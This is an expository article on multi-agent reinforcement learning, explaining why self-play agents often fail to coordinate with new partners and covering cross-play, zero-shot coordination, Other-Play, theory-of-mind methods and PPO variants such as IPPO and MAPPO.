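# Do agents trained against one another coordinate with unfamiliar people? Self-play, opponent modelling and theory of mind in human tests

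## What does it mean for a trained agent to coordinate with a stranger?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several computer programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Researchers have used it to train strong players of board, card and video games, and to coordinate warehouse robots. During training, the agents usually practise with copies of themselves or with other agents that are learning at the same time. Afterwards they may have to play with a stranger, such as a person or an agent from another laboratory. An agent coordinates with a stranger when the two do well together without having practised together. Whether a pair meets that standard depends largely on who the stranger is and how researchers measure performance.

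### Policy, reward and return

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple game in which two players, red and blue, start on opposite sides of an open grid. Two green squares lie at equal distances from them. At each step, each player moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. Each step deducts a point, and the pair earns 3 points for each step they spend on different green squares, but nothing if both are on the same one.

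An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or into probabilities for each possible action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network. The reward is the number that comes back from the environment after each step. The return is the sum of those rewards over an episode, which is one complete run of the game, and the agent's goal, as Murphy (2024) puts it in *Reinforcement Learning*, is to choose the policy with the highest expected sum. (Many researchers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.)

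In the green-square game, an ideal pair walks for three steps, losing 1 point on each, and then gains 3 − 1 = 2 points on each of the remaining 97 steps, for a return of 191. A pair that settles on the same square loses 1 point on each of the 100 steps, for a return of −100.

At the start of training, both policies are random. The two players sometimes end up on different squares by chance, and the learning algorithm makes the moves that led there more likely. After many episodes, they end up on different squares every time. They can do this in two ways, with red going up and blue going down, or the reverse. Each is a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if all players use the same one. The convention a training run arrives at depends on chance factors such as the random starting values of the networks.

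### Games with several players

The standard mathematical model for such situations is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It consists of players, states, a rule for drawing the first state, a transition function, and, for each player, a set of actions and a reward function. At every step all players choose actions at once. Their combined action and the current state determine each player's reward and, through the transition function, the probability of each next state. In many games the players see only part of the state. In the card game Hanabi, for example, they cannot see their own cards. A policy then has to work from the history of what its player has observed.

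Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sort games by how the players' rewards relate. In a fully cooperative game, everyone receives the same reward. In their smallest example, two players each pick A or B, and both get 10 if they match and 0 if they don't. In a fully competitive, or zero-sum, game such as rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is the other's loss. Mixed-motive games lie in between. In the best-known one, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate lose 1 point each, two who defect lose 3 each, and a lone defector loses nothing while the other player loses 5.

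The same rules of movement can produce a fully cooperative game or a partly competitive one, depending on who scores. In the textbook's running example, robots collect apples on a grid, and some apples need the combined skill of two robots. If every robot scores whenever anyone collects an apple, the game is fully cooperative. If only the robots that collect an apple score, they compete for the apples one robot can collect alone but still need each other for the rest.

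Strangers pose a different problem in each class of game. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that all optimal policies in two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable, at least against an optimal opponent, so it does not matter which one the other player has learned. In cooperative games, the players need compatible policies. In mixed-motive games, they may need compatible policies but prefer different outcomes. In the game of Chicken, for example, one stable outcome gives the two players 7 and 2, and another gives them 2 and 7.

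### Self-play, cross-play and the gap between them

In self-play, an agent's partners and opponents during training are copies of itself or agents learning alongside it. Albrecht and colleagues note that some authors use the term to mean that all the agents use the same learning algorithm, while others mean that a single policy plays against itself. Under both definitions, the agent never trains with anyone from outside its own training process.

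Cross-play supplies that meeting. Researchers run the training twice, from different random seeds, and swap the partners. Write J(x, y) for the average return when policy x plays the first seat and policy y the second. Run A produces a pair of policies A₁ and A₂, and run B produces B₁ and B₂. The cross-play score, in the form that Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) give in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, is

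XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ]

The formula averages over both swaps because the seats may differ, for example in who moves first. Here is a table of invented scores:

| | Second seat from run A | Second seat from run B |
|---|---|---|
| First seat from run A | 20 | 4 |
| First seat from run B | 8 | 18 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which average (20 + 18) / 2 = 19. The other two cells are cross-play scores, which average (4 + 8) / 2 = 6. The gap is 13 points, so most of these agents' self-play score depends on having the partner they trained with. With more than two runs, the cross-play score is the mean of all off-diagonal cells. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) writes the same quantity as an expectation over independent runs of one algorithm.

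Real gaps can be larger than the one in the invented example. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve Hanabi agents with a leading method of the time. The agents averaged 23.97 out of a possible 25 points with their own training partners and 2.52 with each other.

A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores does not show that agents coordinate well, because they may play badly with every partner. One approach that Hu and colleagues tried and abandoned produced agents that scored only 1.04 points in self-play and 1.06 in cross-play. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also point out in *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing agents with new partners, that raw averages don't account for the partner's skill. Ten points may be the most that anyone could score with a clumsy partner. They therefore compare the agent's score with that of an approximate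 best response, the policy that scores highest with that partner.

A partner trained from another seed may not be much of a stranger, since the two runs share their code, network design and settings. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this similarity inflates cross-play scores. They trained 176 policies with 22 variants of one method on Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, and excluded the 11 variants that played badly even in self-play. Among the rest, partners from the same variant averaged 4.89 points in cross-play and partners from different variants averaged 4.85. Differences in code therefore seem to matter little, at least for this method in this game. A harder test pairs agents trained with different algorithms, which *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) calls inter-algorithm cross-play.

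### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Hu and colleagues introduced the term zero-shot coordination with a thought experiment. Several firms build self-driving cars that will meet on the road. The firms may agree beforehand on a learning method, but not on the strategies it produces. The problem is to decide which method they should choose.

In one example, two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Agents trained together by self-play settle on one of the 1-point levers and score perfectly with each other. But nothing distinguishes the nine levers, so a partner from another training run will probably have settled on a different one, and the expected score is 1/9, or about 0.11. An agent built for zero-shot coordination pulls the 0.9 lever, because it is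 the only one that two strangers can both single out.

Ad hoc teamwork is the older problem. It has roots in work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005, and Stone and colleagues stated it formally in 2010. A designer controls a single agent, which has to join teammates of any origin and be useful to them. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists the problem's assumptions: the agent has had no chance to coordinate with its teammates in advance, it cannot change how they work, and everyone shares a common objective, though some may also have private aims.

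The levers show why the distinction matters, because the right choice depends on which strangers an agent has prepared for. If the teammates come from self-play, they will pull one of the 1-point levers and never the 0.9 one, so the zero-shot answer scores zero. Treutlein and colleagues observe that an ad hoc agent trained with such teammates would instead pick at random among the nine 1-point levers.

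People are another kind of stranger because they have not run the agreed learning method, so the zero-shot theory does not cover them directly. They also share knowledge that the theory leaves out. When asked where to meet a friend they have lost in New York, many people can choose the same landmark because places have meaning for them, whereas the levers have no labels. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that human strategies resemble the ones their method finds, and they tested this with human players. Treutlein and colleagues also found that the formal problem is flawed because its best solution sometimes needs an arbitrary rule for breaking ties, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid.

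Researchers have since used "zero-shot coordination" more loosely. Mirsky and colleagues treat it as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all players have identical rewards. Jha and colleagues open their paper by defining it as the ability to adapt to a new partner, but when they describe their tests, they reserve the term for partners from the same algorithm. For work with people, the most useful requirement is the one in Ni and colleagues that an agent play well with a new partner without additional learning or explicit communication, which means playing well from the first game.

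An agent can adjust to a new partner during a game even under the condition of "no additional learning". Ni and colleagues give an example with two players, Alice and Bob, and 16 rounds. In each round Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and picks a letter from A to D. Bob then guesses the number, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong. Either player may instead skip the round for zero points. Afterwards Bob learns the true number. A Bob who meets a new Alice does not know her code, and blind guessing loses half a point per round on average. But if his policy takes earlier rounds into account, he can work out the code and use it within the same game, without any change to his network. Adapting over repeated games is a different and easier task, since the agent may carry data about a partner from one game to the next, or even retrain on it. Good results on that task do not show how well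 the agent coordinates in its first game with a new partner.

### Opponent modelling and theory of mind

Bob's guesses about Alice's code are a simple case of opponent modelling, which means predicting another player's actions, goals or type from its behaviour. Engineers also use the term for teammates, though many prefer "partner modelling" or "agent modelling" in that case.

A common method starts from a list of types, each a complete way of playing, and updates the probability of each type as the partner acts. In the green squares example, with invented numbers, the agent considers two equally likely types of partner, one who prefers the upper square and one who prefers the lower. The first type opens with a step up nine times in ten, the second only once in ten. If the partner steps up, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first type to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,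 and the agent heads for the lower square. A person may match none of the types on the list, in which case the method may predict their actions badly.

In engineering papers, theory of mind usually means a neural network that infers what another player sees, believes, wants or attends to. Ni and colleagues use one in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. It takes an observation and outputs a probability for each intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion from the pile. During training, the game environment supplies the correct answers, and the algorithm adjusts the network according to its errors. The agent then uses the network's predictions to choose among several ready-made policies, each suited to a different group of partners.

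In psychology, theory of mind is a general ability to reason about mental states, including one's own. People use it with strangers, in situations that nobody has listed in advance. The cooking network covers only one game and a list of intentions written by its designers, and it could predict those labels accurately without having any notion of another mind. Some networks come closer to the psychological sense. Ni and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network that learned from observed behaviour alone could infer that another agent held a false belief. Even so, a reader can infer little from a system's name about how well it will work with a human partner.

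### Three grades of evidence

Researchers have tested agents with three kinds of stranger: other agents, stand-ins for people, and live people. The stand-ins are either recordings of human play or models of it, called human proxies. Most proxies come from behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy recorded human actions. Wang and colleagues rate the options as follows.

| Test partner | Repeatable | Cost | Differs from training partners | Diverse | Represents the partners met in use |
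|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agents | yes | low | no | no | no |
| Human proxies | yes | medium | yes | no | no |
| Live people | no | high | yes | yes | yes |

These yes-or-no ratings are too crude, and they are part of the authors' argument for their own toolkit, which gets the best mark in every column. But the basic trade-off is real, because the partners that are cheap and repeatable are the least like people.

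Hu and colleagues call cross-play a "cheap proxy" for play with humans, and consider a high cross-play score necessary for success with people. They reason that an agent that cannot play with another trained by the same method from a different random seed is unlikely to manage with a person. This is sensible for agents trained by self-play, but it need not always hold. For example, an agent that has learned always to let others through a doorway first may work well with people but get stuck when it meets another agent like itself.

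A high cross-play score does not guarantee that an agent will coordinate well with people. The self-play agent that Hu and colleagues used as the baseline in a human test scored 23.99 with itself, 20.99 with agents trained from other seeds, and 9.15 with people. Their own agent came from a method that averaged 22.07 in cross-play, only about a point more (and over a more varied set of partners), but it scored 15.75 with people. Cross-play scores ranked the two correctly but were almost no use for predicting how large the gap between them would be with people, or how far both would fall.

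Results with stand-ins may not hold with live people. A recorded player cannot react, so if the agent blocks a corridor, the recording carries on as though the way were clear. A proxy does react, but it has learned from the situations in its data, and a new kind of partner can easily create situations that the data never contained. Wang and colleagues argue that cloned proxies do not reproduce real human behaviour and are not varied enough. An agent may also do well with a proxy by fitting the proxy's quirks, particularly if both were trained on similar data.

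Tests with live people answer the question only for the people and game tested. The human scores in Hanabi came from 20 members of a board game club, who knew the game but were not experts and played once with each agent. Hu and colleagues describe those results as preliminary.

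## Why do agents that play well with their training partners fail with new ones?

Self-play produced AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go better than any person. Similar training has produced Hanabi agents that score about 24 points with their training partners but under 3 when paired with agents from separate training runs. Much of the difference comes from the kind of game. In a two-player zero-sum game, self-play aims for the strategy with the best possible worst case, which is safe against any opponent. That guarantee doesn't hold in most other games.

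### Two-player zero-sum games

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. If self-play converges, it reaches an equilibrium. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with probability one third. A player who does this breaks even on average against any opponent, including one who always plays rock.

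MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, trace this safety to a result John von Neumann proved in 1928. In two-player games where the payoffs add up to a constant, every equilibrium strategy has the best possible worst-case payoff.

It follows that strategies from separate training runs are interchangeable. Suppose one run ends at the equilibrium (x₁, y₁) and another at (x₂, y₂), and let u(x, y) be the first player's average winnings, which are the second player's losses. Then

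u(x₁, y₂) ≥ u(x₁, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₂) ≥ u(x₁, y₂)

The first inequality holds because y₁ is the second player's best reply to x₁, so switching to y₂ cannot reduce the first player's winnings. The second holds because x₁ is the first player's best reply to y₁. The last two hold for the same reasons at the other equilibrium. The chain starts and ends with the same value, so all its values are equal, and x₁ does as well against the stranger y₂ as against its training partner.

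The guarantee covers exact equilibria, which real training may not reach. Murphy warns that in games with hidden information, simple self-play can cycle between strategies, for example from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. A strong agent can also be far from equilibrium. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA, without human data, on a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy. In 26 games against top human players, it averaged 78% after a correction for luck, although those players could practise against it as often as they liked. But a second agent, trained only to exploit DORA, beat it about 90% of the time.

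### Cooperation and additional players

MacQueen and Wright use a matching game to show what goes wrong outside this class of games. Two players score only if both choose a or both choose b. Both outcomes are equilibria, but a player who learned a in self-play scores nothing with one who learned b. The chain of inequalities fails at its first step, which depends on the assumption that whatever hurts one player helps the other.

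More training does not remove the problem. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* (2022) notes that in games involving cooperation, self-play cannot guarantee good results with people, even with infinite computing power. For instance, agents that invented a language from scratch would almost certainly not invent English.

A third player can break the guarantee even if the payoffs still sum to a constant. In MacQueen and Wright's game Offense-Defense, players 1 and 2 can each attack the other or attack player 0, who can either defend or relax. In one equilibrium, players 1 and 2 attack each other while player 0 relaxes. If only one of them switches to attacking player 0, its gain from player 0 is cancelled by its loss to the other attacker. But if both switch, both gain, and player 0 loses heavily without having changed strategy.

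Full Diplomacy has seven players, and attacks usually need support from a neighbour. Allies can coordinate in many ways, but an order to support an attack must match the attack exactly. Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA on this version twice, from different random seeds, and put one copy from one run among six from the other. With equal skill, each player would score 14.3%. The lone agents scored 7.5% and 3.2%. A single DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games, scored 11%, while a single SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. Each group seems to have its own way of playing, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

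Self-play sometimes works well with more than two players, and agents trained this way have beaten professionals at six-player poker. MacQueen and Wright propose that poker behaves roughly like a collection of two-player contests. They prove that self-play strategies carry over to new opponents when a game is close enough to that form and an equilibrium of the whole game is nearly an equilibrium of each contest. Their experiments with Leduc poker, a much smaller game, support the idea.

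### Private codes in a signalling game

The effect of a mismatch is easy to calculate in a game designed by Ni and colleagues. Bob guesses Alice's number from the letter she sends, gaining a point if he is right and losing one if he is wrong. With four numbers and four letters, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 codes that give each number its own letter. All are equally good, and a Bob who trained with Alice earns +1 in every round.

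Now suppose that Bob meets an Alice from another training run, whose code could be any of the 24, and continues to guess by his old one. For each number there is one chance in four that she sends the letter he expects. His average is therefore ¼ × 1 + ¾ × (−1) = −0.5 per round, or −8 over the 16 rounds, compared with +16 with his training partner. The result with a particular Alice depends on how many numbers the two codes share:

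| Numbers on which the codes agree | Codes out of 24 | Bob's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −1 |
| 1 | 8 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | +1 |

Agreement on exactly three is impossible, because the fourth would then match too. In 17 of the 24 cases, Bob would do better to skip every round and score zero.

Bob can do much better than that by adapting, because he learns the true number after each round. He skips the round whenever he sees a new letter, notes the number that goes with it, and guesses correctly whenever that letter returns. Once he knows three letters, he can work out the fourth by elimination. If every number is equally likely in every round, this strategy earns about 13 points out of 16 on average with an Alice he has never met.

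Ordinary self-play gives Bob no reason to learn this, because his training partner's code soon stops changing and remembering earlier rounds doesn't help him. Practice with many different Alices does reward remembering. But Ni and colleagues found that a single Bob trained this way tended towards a fixed compromise as the number of Alices grew, so they added a theory-of-mind method for choosing among specialised Bobs.

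### Situations the agent has never seen

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that clashing conventions explain little of why agents fail with new partners in the cooking game Overcooked. A new partner may follow much the same plan as the training partner but take another route or arrive a moment later. These differences are enough to put the agent in a situation it never met in training, where a neural network may act unpredictably.

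The Button Game illustrates this. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of N buttons. Each button controls two light bulbs. The even-numbered bulb lights up for a cat and the odd-numbered bulb for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and names the animal, scoring +10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. He and Alice don't need to agree on a code, because an even-numbered bulb always means cat. But agents trained in self-play failed with new partners, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

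To find out how much of the problem in Overcooked is of this kind, the researchers trained ten agents separately in self-play, then ten more with a wider range of starting points. For the second group, they repeatedly had all pairs of agents play together, saved every tenth state, and started later training episodes from saved states chosen at random. Each agent still trained only with itself, for the same number of steps as in the first group. The table gives average scores in the five standard kitchens.

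| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Wider starts: self-play | Wider starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens had almost no gap between self-play and cross-play scores to begin with. The gap fell from 61 points to 8 in Forced Coordination and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring, cross-play scores doubled, but the gap fell only from 118 to 71 because some agents also found better strategies for self-play.

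Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of states causes most of the gap. That is a fair conclusion for Forced Coordination, but the remaining gaps in the other two kitchens are about a quarter of the self-play score. The test also favoured the agents, because their partners were the same ten whose games had supplied the starting states. Each agent had therefore practised in situations that its future partners tended to create, whereas a real stranger may create others.

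All of these partners were agents. The researchers also tried an online demonstration themselves, playing with agents from earlier work. When they put plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or picked up and put down the same onion over and over, though they had all the skills needed to make more soup. This was an informal trial, but the behaviour looks more like confusion in an unfamiliar situation than a clash of conventions. (Training an agent in many different kitchens is another way to widen its experience.)

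### What the redesigned game adds

In the original Overcooked, both players see everything, so neither has to tell the other anything. Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2, a version in which each player sees only the nearby part of the kitchen. The recipe changes at random, and in the main test kitchens only one player can see it. A correct delivery earns 20 points, and a wrong one can lose 20.

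They designed three kinds of kitchen around this. In Grounded Coordination, the player who knows the recipe can take a penalty to press a button that shows it to the other player, or can use a private signal, such as leaving an ingredient on a certain counter. Test-Time Protocol Formation has no such button, but both players learn whether a delivery was correct, so they could work out a code as they play, much as the adaptive Bob does. In Demo Cook, the uninformed player has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the other player puts in the pot.

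Training from a wider range of starting states no longer solved the problem. In the simple version of the Test-Time kitchen, agents trained this way averaged 161 points with themselves and −55 with each other, compared with 145 and −81 for ordinary self-play. In the simple Grounded kitchen, the wider range raised the average score with each other only from −55 to −17, but in the simple version of Demo Cook it raised that score from 36 to 112. The signals in Demo Cook have a meaning that any cook could work out, so practice in more situations can teach an agent to read them.

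### Telling the two causes apart

If mismatched conventions cause the failure, an agent may have seen every signal in training and still misread a new partner, because partners use the same signal to mean different things. New pairs whose conventions happen to match should play as well as pairs that trained together. Training in more varied situations will not help unless the agent also learns to avoid arbitrary signals or to work out during the game what its partner's signals mean. The Test-Time kitchens fit this description.

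If agents fail with new partners because they face unfamiliar situations, they will fail even when the right move does not depend on the partner's habits, and practice from more starting points will help even though the players have not agreed on any conventions. The Button Game and Forced Coordination fit this explanation.

The two causes often occur together. Gessler and colleagues suspect that Coordination Ring has two equally good strategies, and that a partner who follows one leads an agent trained on the other into states it doesn't know. Both causes are also present in the signalling game. After one round with a new Alice, Bob may have seen the letter B paired with the number 3, which never happened in his training. He can learn from such surprises only if he has practised with them.

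### Other-Play and its limits

Hu and colleagues designed Other-Play to deal with conventions. It uses the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling its states and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. The agent trains with a copy of itself whose labels have been shuffled. If φ is a relabelling drawn at random, and J is the average return, the agent looks for the policy π that maximises

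J_OP(π) = E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where π₁ and π₂ are the policy's parts for the two players. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give a one-round game that shows the effect. Both players receive the amount in the cell they choose together:

| | Partner: 1 | Partner: 2 | Partner: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
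| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping the names of actions 1 and 2 doesn't change the payoff table. Self-play agents learn "always 1" or "always 2" and earn 2 when paired with themselves, but two agents trained separately match only half the time, so they average 0. Other-Play swaps the partner's labels in half of the training episodes, so "always 1" averages 0. The agent instead learns "always 3", which earns 1 in every episode.

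In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used a method called Other-Play, which shuffles the card colours separately for each player to rule out codes such as "a blue hint means discard your first card". Other-Play raised the average cross-play score of their basic agent from 2.52 to 15.32. An extra training task, predicting whether a card was playable, raised it to 17.65 without Other-Play, and the two together gave 22.07, so Other-Play was not responsible for all of the improvement. In a test with 20 people, the agent with both additions outscored a self-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

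The method removes only the conventions that its list of symmetries covers. One of the Hanabi agents learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which means the same thing however the colours are reshuffled. A designer also has to know the symmetries beforehand, and in Overcooked they differ from kitchen to kitchen. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) presents a way to learn them, but Forkel and colleagues note that a more recent algorithm for learning symmetries finds only approximate ones and may miss some. Even with a complete list, there can be several best policies that do not coordinate well with one another.

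Forkel and colleagues found that a simpler change can have the same effect without any list. Standard training gives agents a small bonus for keeping their actions random, so that they continue to explore. In two-player Hanabi, increasing the weight of this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 raised cross-play scores from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play scores stayed at about 24.5. They proved that, in an idealised form of the training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which respects all the game's symmetries. More random agents also visit more states, so the Hanabi improvement may come partly from addressing each of the two causes of failure. In the card game Yokai, the bonus that closed the gap between self-play and cross-play was so large that the agents barely learned to play.

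Other-Play also did poorly in the redesigned kitchens. Its cross-play averages in the simple versions were 4 in Grounded Coordination, −3 in Test-Time and 47 in Demo Cook. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) got 117 in the simple Demo Cook kitchen. The gain came mainly from centring each agent's view on itself, which prevented codes tied to fixed positions on the map. But ordinary self-play reached 104 in their set-up, and the difference is within the margin of error.

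Agents face a more basic limit when all the options are equivalent and there is no safe alternative like action 3. Benintendi and colleagues tested this with a game where two agents must pick the same card out of five. Self-play agents succeeded with their own partners but did no better than chance with others. Other-Play agents did no better than chance with anyone, including themselves, because the method had removed every convention they could have used to coordinate. When the researchers let each agent see which cards its partner's network was attending to, and trained both to focus on the same card, separately trained agents succeeded in 82% of games. A human partner has no such attention map to share, and the researchers did not test the method with people.

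## How do MAPPO, IPPO, ToM2C and attention-based agents take account of other players?

Benintendi and colleagues' card-picking agents dropped to chance performance when they could no longer see a partner's attention, even though the rest of the method was unchanged. An agent can take account of a person only by using what it sees the person do.

*Inverse Attention Agents for Multi-Agent Systems* (Long, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares six agents that differ in how far they try to take account of other players. MAPPO, IPPO and MAA2C are standard methods with no component devoted to other players. ToM2C* predicts other agents' goals. The self-attention agent weighs the objects and players around it, and the inverse-attention agent also estimates how its teammates weigh them. All six learn in the same basic way, with one network choosing actions and another evaluating the results.

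### Actors, critics and PPO

The acting network, or actor, is the policy. The judging network, or critic, estimates the return still to come from the current situation. After each step, the learning algorithm compares what happened with the critic's estimate:

δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

Here r is the reward, V is the critic's estimate of the points still to come, and γ is the discount factor. For example, in the green-square game with γ = 1 and some invented numbers, Red is two steps from a free square and the critic's estimate is 150. Red loses 1 point by stepping towards the square, and the estimate rises to 155. Then δ = −1 + 155 − 150 = 4, so the step went 4 points better than the critic's estimate. Adding up δ over this step and the following ones, with less weight on later steps, gives the action's advantage, A. If A is positive, the algorithm makes the action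 more likely in that situation.

The hard part is deciding how much more likely. The data came from the old policy and may be misleading about a very different one, so a large update can ruin what the agent has learned. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a simple remedy, usually known as PPO. Let ρ be the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

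min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5:

| Advantage | New probability | ρ | ρA | With ρ clipped | Amount that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| +4 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| −4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| −4 | 0.7 | 1.4 | −5.6 | −4.8 | −5.6 |

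The algorithm gains nothing by raising the probability of a good action above 0.6 or cutting that of a bad action below 0.4. But if an update makes a bad action more likely, as in the last row, the full penalty applies. These limits let the algorithm safely reuse the same batch of experience several times. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82, while the same method without clipping averaged −0.39.

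Schulman and colleagues designed PPO for a single learner, such as a simulated robot or a player of Atari games, and its formula has no term for other players.

### IPPO: other players as part of the environment

Independent PPO (IPPO) trains each member of a team with PPO as though it were alone. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) gave each agent an actor and a critic that receive only that agent's observations. Teammates appear in those observations just as obstacles do. If a teammate tends to turn left at a certain point, the agent can learn to leave room there, but no part of it represents the teammate's reasons for turning.

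The approach has two known weaknesses. All the agents learn at once, so each agent's environment keeps changing. An agent also can't always distinguish bad luck from the effects of a teammate trying something new. If red walks to the upper square and blue happens to try the same one, red's algorithm records only a bad result for a usually good move.

Clipping seems to help with the first problem, because teammates that change slowly are easier to learn alongside. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed it, IPPO did poorly on all six game maps in this test, and lowering the learning rate did not compensate. They did not measure how fast the environment changed, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

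"Independent" is also slightly exaggerated, because in the original version of IPPO all teammates share one set of network parameters. They follow the same policy, each using its own observations. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) therefore classes IPPO with shared parameters as a form of centralised training.

### MAPPO and MAA2C: a critic that sees more

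Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) keeps the actor but changes the critic. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) popularised a version in which the critic receives information about the whole game that the actor lacks. In Hanabi, for example, the critic can see the actor's own cards, but the actor cannot. This is possible because the agent uses the critic only during training and then plays with the actor alone.

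In an invented Hanabi position, the team will finish with 23 points if the agent's hidden cards are good and 17 if they are poor, whatever the agent does now. A critic that can't see the cards estimates 20, so the same action gets an advantage of +3 in one game and −3 in the next. The centralised critic, which sees them, estimates 23 and 17, so the advantage is 0 both times. This removes the noise from the hidden cards, and the actor learns from the differences its own actions make.

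MAPPO does not build a model of other players. Its critic estimates what the team will score from the current point in the game, so the estimates depend on the teammates, but only on those present in training. The critic is not used when the agent is paired with a stranger, and the actor's policy is fitted to the old team. Yu and colleagues point out that MAPPO does well in Hanabi, where players have to reason about one another's intentions, without explicitly modelling intentions.

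They also found that MAPPO needs smaller policy updates than single-agent PPO. Reusing each batch too often hurt training on harder tasks, so they recommend at most ten passes over each batch on those tasks, and a clipping limit below 0.2. They suspect the other learners are again the reason, because smaller changes to each agent's policy give the others a more stable environment.

MAA2C is a simpler relative. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, use the name for an older method, also known as Central-V, whose critic sees the state of the whole game. It has no clipping and can use each batch only once. Its independent counterpart is IA2C, so the four methods differ in two respects:

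| | Critic sees one agent's observations | Critic sees the whole game |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over each batch, no clipping | IA2C | MAA2C |
| Several passes, with clipping | IPPO | MAPPO |

### How IPPO and MAPPO compared

The first papers disagreed about whether IPPO or MAPPO was stronger. Both used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II in which each agent controls one unit against the game's built-in program. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported that IPPO did far better than MAPPO on some hard maps, but they took their MAPPO scores from an anonymous benchmark paper. Their own version of a centralised critic also did much worse than IPPO. A few months later, Yu and colleagues found almost no difference between IPPO and MAPPO. The table gives the median percentage of battles won on the three hard maps that appear in both comparisons.

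| Map | IPPO, 2020 paper | MAPPO, 2020 paper | IPPO, 2021 paper | MAPPO, 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 9 | 84 | 88 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 | 83 | 84 |

The gap shrank from 80 points to 2, so it probably had more to do with the details of the software than with the idea of a centralised critic. One such detail is the critic's input. StarCraft's summary of the whole battle leaves out facts about the individual agent, such as which moves are open to it. Yu and colleagues got better results on the harder maps when they gave the critic both the summary and the agent's own observations.

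In Hanabi, the centralised critic helped more in larger teams. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.00 points and MAPPO 23.89, but with five players, IPPO averaged 20.75 and MAPPO 23.04.

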